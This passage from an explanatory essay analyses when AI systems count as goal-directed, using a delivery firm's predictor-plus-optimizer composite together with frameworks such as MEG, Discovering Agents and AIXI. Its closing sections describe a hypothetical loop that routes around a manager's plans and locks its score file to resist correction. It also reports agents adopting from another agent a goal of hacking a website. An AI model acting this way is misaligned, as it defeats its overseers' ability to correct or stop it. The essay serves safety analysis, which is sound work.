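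Such a model may still list options and compare their consequences in its reasoning, but no outside code makes it do so. Access to a good predictor doesn't ensure that a model will use it well either. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try out actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting. Some used the copy in fewer than 1% of cases, and on average most did worse with access to it. The GPT-5 models were the exception, so newer agents may well make better use of such a tool. Developers are also trying to train agents to forecast before they act. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) describes an agent that learns to predict consequences internally and use the prediction to choose its next action.

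Because of these differences, the argument about composites only partly applies to the leading agents. At the delivery firm, anyone can read the score, change it and work out which action the loop will choose next. A reinforcement-learning agent has a reward during training but no score in the deployed program. What it has learned to pursue may also differ from what the reward measured. A user can redirect it with new instructions, but can't calculate the result from a table of forecasts. The firm can also shorten the list of actions or change the target date in the query. For the trained agent, the closest equivalents are restricting its tools and changing its training, but neither puts a known limit on which outcomes influence its choices.

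The safety case for a disinterested predictor doesn't apply to these models either, because their training selects them for the results of their actions. A developer who uses one as the predictor in a loop may be relying on a system that already favours some outcomes. Of the language models in these experiments, RAP's LLaMA-33B comes closest to a pure predictor, since its training only rewarded predicting text. Even so, that training falls well short of Bengio's design, which uses labelled data and a Bayesian target.

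The argument about composites applies more directly when a program runs a trained agent many times and keeps the candidate with the best score, as in *SpecBench*. The outer program is a maximizing loop with a score that people can read and edit. But each candidate comes from an agent with its own learned tendencies, which would remain if the outer loop were removed.

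## Which part of the system is goal-directed

The delivery firm's software needs both parts to make a choice, because the predictor only produces forecasts and the maximizing loop can't choose without forecasts to compare. Whether the goal lies only in the combination depends on what "goal-directed" means, and researchers use several definitions that classify the same software differently.

### Goals as an aid to prediction

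*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance as the view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

Someone who can't see the firm's code, but assumes that the system "wants" parcels, can predict that it will switch to rerouting when drivers are short. Someone with the forecast table can calculate the same answer, so how useful the assumption is depends partly on what the observer knows. For the predictor alone, the most useful assumption is that it aims at accuracy. Assuming that it wants parcels wouldn't help anyone predict that its forecast for hiring is 1,120. The loop alone returns the largest number it receives, and attributing a goal to it adds nothing to that description.

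Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, discusses an "old reflex" to say that software can't have goals because the goal belongs to the operator. Levine thinks this is right for calculators and compilers, but finds Dennett's approach increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, which they got from another AI agent, not from a person. The firm's composite is closer to the calculator, because a manager chose parcels and typed the choice into the program.

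### Search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal structure instead of its behaviour. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. By this definition, a bottle cap isn't an optimizer even though it keeps water in the bottle, but the person who designed it was.

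The composite easily meets this definition, because its objective is the score U and its search is the loop. Without a predictor, the loop is a search procedure with nothing to rank. Whether the predictor meets the definition depends on how it works internally. It might forecast a competitor's prices by searching for the price that earns the competitor the most. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, a game-playing network that runs a tree search as part of estimating the value of each action. Taken literally, their definition would count a predictor that works this way as an optimizer. But the search only helps to calculate the forecast, and the predictor doesn't choose the forecast for its effects, so finding search inside a predictor isn't enough to show that it prefers some outcomes to others.

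The definition also excludes some systems that behave just like the composite. For example, a network that copies the loop's choices may contain no search. The 2019 paper leaves open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

### Acting differently when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change how it chooses if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

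Their formal test uses a causal diagram in which every variable has a mechanism, a second variable that fixes how the first depends on its causes. For the firm, let D be the chosen action, N the number of parcels delivered and R the revenue, so that D affects N and N affects R. Let D̃, Ñ and R̃ be their mechanisms. D̃ is thus the rule that selects the action. The test identifies D as a decision and N as its goal if two conditions hold:

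1. D̃ responds to a change in Ñ even after experimenters stop N from affecting anything else.
2. D̃ no longer responds to Ñ once experimenters stop D from affecting anything.

To check the first condition, suppose the firm's clients pay a flat fee, so the number of parcels delivered doesn't affect revenue. A driver shortage then cuts deliveries under hiring to 1,010, and the loop switches to rerouting. To check the second, suppose deliveries don't depend on the action, and the firm delivers 1,000 parcels in one trial and 1,100 in another. All the options tie in both trials, so the code keeps the first one on the list. Both conditions hold, so parcels are the composite's goal. Revenue isn't its goal, because changing what clients pay per parcel doesn't change the choice.

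The composite passes only if the predictor receives information about the shortage, from the query or through retraining. Otherwise it keeps forecasting 1,120 and the loop keeps hiring. Kenton and colleagues treat a thermostat similarly. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. A composite with a frozen predictor may also be an agent only in combination with the people who update it.

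Adding the manager can also change the system's goal. If clients start paying for low mileage instead of parcels, the composite alone keeps hiring drivers, but the manager edits the score. The composite plus manager pursues revenue, and parcels are only a means to it.

The closest example in the paper is an actor-critic system, in which a critic forecasts the reward from each action and an actor uses those forecasts to choose what to do. The test identifies two agents. The actor's goal is a high forecast, and the critic's goal is a forecast that matches the actual reward. A coarser diagram without the critic shows one agent trying to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues warn against treating the critic as the only agent and the actor as ordinary machinery, because an analyst would then wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world. Anyone who judged the firm's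 composite by its predictor alone would make the same mistake.

Unlike this actor, a hand-written loop has a selection rule that never adapts, so it fails the test unless we count its programmer as part of the system. The critic is more worrying than the firm's predictor because, if developers train it on the rewards that follow its own advice, it can reduce its errors by steering the actor towards actions whose rewards are easy to forecast. Bengio's consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this, so a predictor trained that way should fail the test.

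### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a single decision among |A| actions, with U as the proposed goal,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_\beta(a\mid s)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s]}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a',s]}}$$

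Here π is the system's actual behaviour in each situation s. The formula compares it with a model agent, π_β, which favours actions that serve U. At β = 0 the model agent chooses at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes. MEG measures how much better the best-fitting model agent predicts the system's behaviour than random guessing does. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. This mouse scores 0.19, while a mouse that always finds the cheese scores the maximum for two actions, log 2, or about 0.69.

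In an ordinary week, the parcel-counting loop always hires drivers. Its MEG for parcels is log 3, or 1.10, the maximum for three actions. Its MEG for miles is also 1.10, because hiring results in the most miles and MEG gives the same score to always choosing the worst action as to always choosing the best. MEG therefore can't distinguish the two goals using only one kind of week. Suppose drivers are scarce in half the weeks, and the loop reroutes the vans in those weeks. Its MEG for parcels stays at 1.10. If each action involves the same mileage as before, its MEG for miles falls to 0, because the loop now averages 9,000 miles, the same as choosing at random.

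The measure also falls when a goal is easy to achieve. If rerouting delivered as many parcels as hiring, assuming the loop aims to deliver parcels wouldn't let us predict which of the two it would pick, and its MEG would be log 3 − log 2, or 0.41. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar fall in a small simulated world when they enlarged the area that counted as success.

The predictor's MEG for the goal of more parcels is 0 if nobody acts on its forecasts, since the paper proves that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect. It is slightly higher when the predictor is connected to the loop. If we treat its three parcel forecasts as one decision, and each could take any of 1,000 values, there are a billion possible tables. Accurate forecasts rank the best action first, which only about a third of the tables do, so the MEG for more parcels is about 1.10. The MEG for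 accuracy is the maximum, log 1,000,000,000, or 20.7. An accurate predictor can therefore look slightly goal-directed towards whatever its user is maximizing.

The composite's MEG depends on how often the manager accepts the advice. If the manager always does, MEG stays at 1.10. If the manager accepts a recommendation to hire 30% of the time and otherwise changes nothing, MEG drops to 0.06. Even that 0.06 reflects a tendency towards fewer deliveries, because the firm delivers 1,036 parcels on average and would deliver 1,053 by choosing at random.

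MEG depends heavily on which variables the researchers include, so a system may score low because nobody measured the thing it pursues. MEG can also confuse means with ends. The paper proves that if the firm's choice affects revenue only through parcels, MEG for parcels is at least as high as MEG for revenue, even when the manager cares only about money. The test in *Discovering Agents* can distinguish the two goals, because experimenters can cut the link between parcels and revenue. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that behaviour alone may not reveal a capable system's goal, because a system with a misaligned goal may act helpfully when that serves the goal.

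| System | Does assuming a goal aid prediction? | Does it search for a high score? | Would it adapt to changed effects? | MEG for parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone | Only the goal of accuracy | Unknown without looking inside | No | 0 if nobody acts on it |
| Loop alone | No | Yes, but it has no forecasts to rank | No | 0 if its inputs are random |
| Composite | Yes, parcels | Yes | Yes, if the predictor hears of the change | 1.10 |
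| Composite plus manager | Yes, usually revenue | Yes | Yes, with revenue as the goal | 0.06 to 1.10 in these examples |

The definitions give the same answer on whether the composite system is goal-directed, at least when its predictor receives the new information. They differ more on the parts and on what the manager adds.

### AIXI as the limiting case

AIXI takes the composite to its extreme. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, built it by putting a universal predictor into the standard equations for choosing actions under uncertainty. The predictor, ξ, is a weighted mixture of all computable environments. Each environment starts with a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts what AIXI observes. Without discounting, AIXI chooses its next action by

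$$a_t^{*}=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\,\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\bigl(r_t+\dots+r_m\bigr)\,\xi(e_t\dots e_m\mid h,\,a_t\dots a_m)$$

Here h is the history so far, and each input e contains an observation and a reward r. The sums average over possible inputs, and the maximizations model AIXI as also choosing the best action at each later step, up to the last step m.

Only the weights in the mixture ξ change with experience, and they are used only for prediction. The reward sum and the maximization are fixed. Researchers still generally call AIXI an agent, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) does so while describing the mixture as its "world model". So a composite can be an agent even if its only learned part is a predictor. Such composites vary in power. AIXI considers every sequence of actions over its whole lifetime and needs unlimited computing power, while the firm's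 loop compares three actions for one week.

AIXI's goal is also harder to edit than the firm's. Its reward is part of its input, because Hutter wanted people to "dictate what is good and what is wrong". The line that adds up the rewards never changes. To redirect AIXI, people have to change what they reward, and AIXI has to learn about the change.

The predictor also has guarantees that the agent lacks. In one of Hutter's examples, the first action leads to either "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or "hell", where every later reward is 0. AIXI can't know in advance which action leads where. A system that only predicts a sequence can recover from a wrong guess, but an agent that picks the wrong action here never can. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) states more generally that accurate predictions along the path an agent took don't establish the value of actions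 it never tried. Meulemans and colleagues add that with badly chosen starting weights, AIXI may never come to act optimally.

### Why a world model is not enough

The theorem in *General agents contain world models* runs from competence to prediction. It covers a finite environment in which the agent sees everything relevant and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal as an input, and the goal may have up to n steps. Suppose that for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy. Its choices then reveal the probability P of each transition to within

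$$|\hat{P}-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an agent that does at least half as well as the best policy, the bound for a transition with a 50% probability is about 14 percentage points with 51-step goals and 1.4 points with 5,001-step goals.

The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a van arrives on time on 70% of its trips. The agent commits to either "at most r of the next 100 trips are on time" or "more than r are", and succeeds if the option it chose comes true. A competent agent picks the second option when r is low and the first when r is high, so the probability can be estimated from the value of r at which it switches, about 70. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to environments the agent only partly observes.

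A system can have an accurate model of the world without pursuing goals, so the converse is false. The firm's predictor and a printed list of every transition probability are both examples, since neither contains a rule for choosing anything. The theorem can't supply such a rule, because its agent gets each goal from outside. It shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. Pursuing a goal also doesn't always require a model. The same paper proves that an agent can be optimal at goals it must reach in a single step even if its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

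The theorem still matters for the composite because it implies that a developer who builds a general and accurate predictor has built something every sufficiently general agent needs. The rest of the agent can take little code, as the firm's loop does.

### A dispute about chess moves

After Bengio and his co-authors published the Scientist AI proposal in 2025, readers on an online forum argued over its distinction between agents and non-agents. The paper had contrasted a chess engine with a classifier. One critic pointed out that a developer could train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality. The classifier would become a chess player as soon as somebody treated its outputs as moves, with no change to the model.

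The classifier in this example is a predictor, and the rule "play the move with the highest rating" is a maximizing loop. So the critic is right that the model doesn't need to change, but someone has changed the system by adding the rule.

Another participant argued that training, not use, makes a system an agent. Several others disagreed, pointing out that surrounding code can add agency after training. The firm's case supports their view of composite systems, because its loop was not involved in the predictor's training.

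The first participant then gave a better argument. An agent is worrying because it selects its outputs to bring about an outcome, even when people try to prevent it, so its outputs must depend on how people will respond. An oracle picks its answers by a standard such as truth, which doesn't depend on how anyone will use them, so acting on its answers doesn't turn it into an agent. The participant excluded self-fulfilling forecasts from this argument.

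This is a good defence of the predictor, but it doesn't extend to the composite. Suppose the manager plans to cancel any advertisement for drivers. The predictor forecasts 1,000 parcels if the software places an advertisement, and 1,120 if it books drivers through an agency whose bills the manager never reads. The loop picks the agency, which gets around the manager's plan, even though the predictor gave its actual estimates and didn't choose them to influence the result.

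### Which disagreements are about words

Two people disagree only about words if they expect the same outputs from the same software in every situation. By that standard, it doesn't matter much whether the chess classifier "becomes" a player or part of one. Whether an agent must carry out its own choices is also partly a matter of usage. Hutter calls any system an agent if it interacts with an environment in cycles and each output depends on the history. That could include a predictor that answers one question after another.

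Other disagreements are about facts, such as whether a predictor has a hidden stake in parcels, which would change its forecasts. The forum participants disagreed about how likely training is to produce such a stake. One thought that a system trained for years on a company's share price would almost certainly become an agent, and that a system trained only on its answers would be much less likely to. Another replied that agency is useful, so developers may need more computing power to reach the same ability without it, and the extra power could bring agency back. They agreed on the direct effect of the training but had no measurement of its overall effect.

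The choice of definition matters for regulation because a rule needs a threshold. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposed test of AI intentionality that draws on American case law and philosophical texts, with levels that would serve as thresholds for managing risk. Part of the test rates how stable a system's goal is, including whether it survives attempts to redirect the system. The firm's composite would rate surprisingly high on this part, because users can't change the score it maximizes through a query, although anyone with access to the file can change it in seconds. A regulator that relied on the rating might worry more about the composite than about a chatbot that users can easily redirect.

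A rule that covered only models trained as agents would be too narrow, because it would exempt the firm's predictor and everything people built on it. It makes more sense to apply rules about power or autonomy to the composite, including its score, its candidate set and its permission to act. Rules about accuracy and about who may query the model would apply to the predictor.

### Responsibility and the off switch

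When the goal is one line of code, a firm can usually trace a bad result to a person's decision. If the loop leaves every van in the depot because the score counts only miles, the fault lies mainly with whoever wrote the score and approved that option. If hiring brings in 1,010 parcels and the predictor had forecast 1,120, the firm should look at the predictor's supplier, or at whoever failed to enter the driver shortage. In either case, the manager who let the software act without review shares responsibility. All of these people remain responsible even if we say the composite pursues parcels, just as directors remain responsible when a company has goals. Tracing is harder when another program writes the score, as happened with the agents that got their goal from another agent, but someone still gave that program permission to set goals.

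The firm only has to stop the loop to end the pursuit of parcels, and it can leave the predictor running for other questions. But stopping the loop doesn't cancel contracts already made or stop other copies of the program.

An easily edited scoring line is a safeguard only if the manager keeps access to it. Suppose the score counts parcels delivered over four weeks, and the manager plans to switch it to miles after the first. The loop would then reroute the vans for the remaining three weeks and deliver 1,040 parcels a week instead of 1,120, a loss of 240. If the predictor predicts this and the candidate set includes locking the file that holds the score, the loop will lock the file. The firm should keep both the score and the off switch outside anything the loop can affect. This is simple if the program can only post advertisements and plan routes, but much harder if it can write code or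 persuade the manager to leave the score alone.
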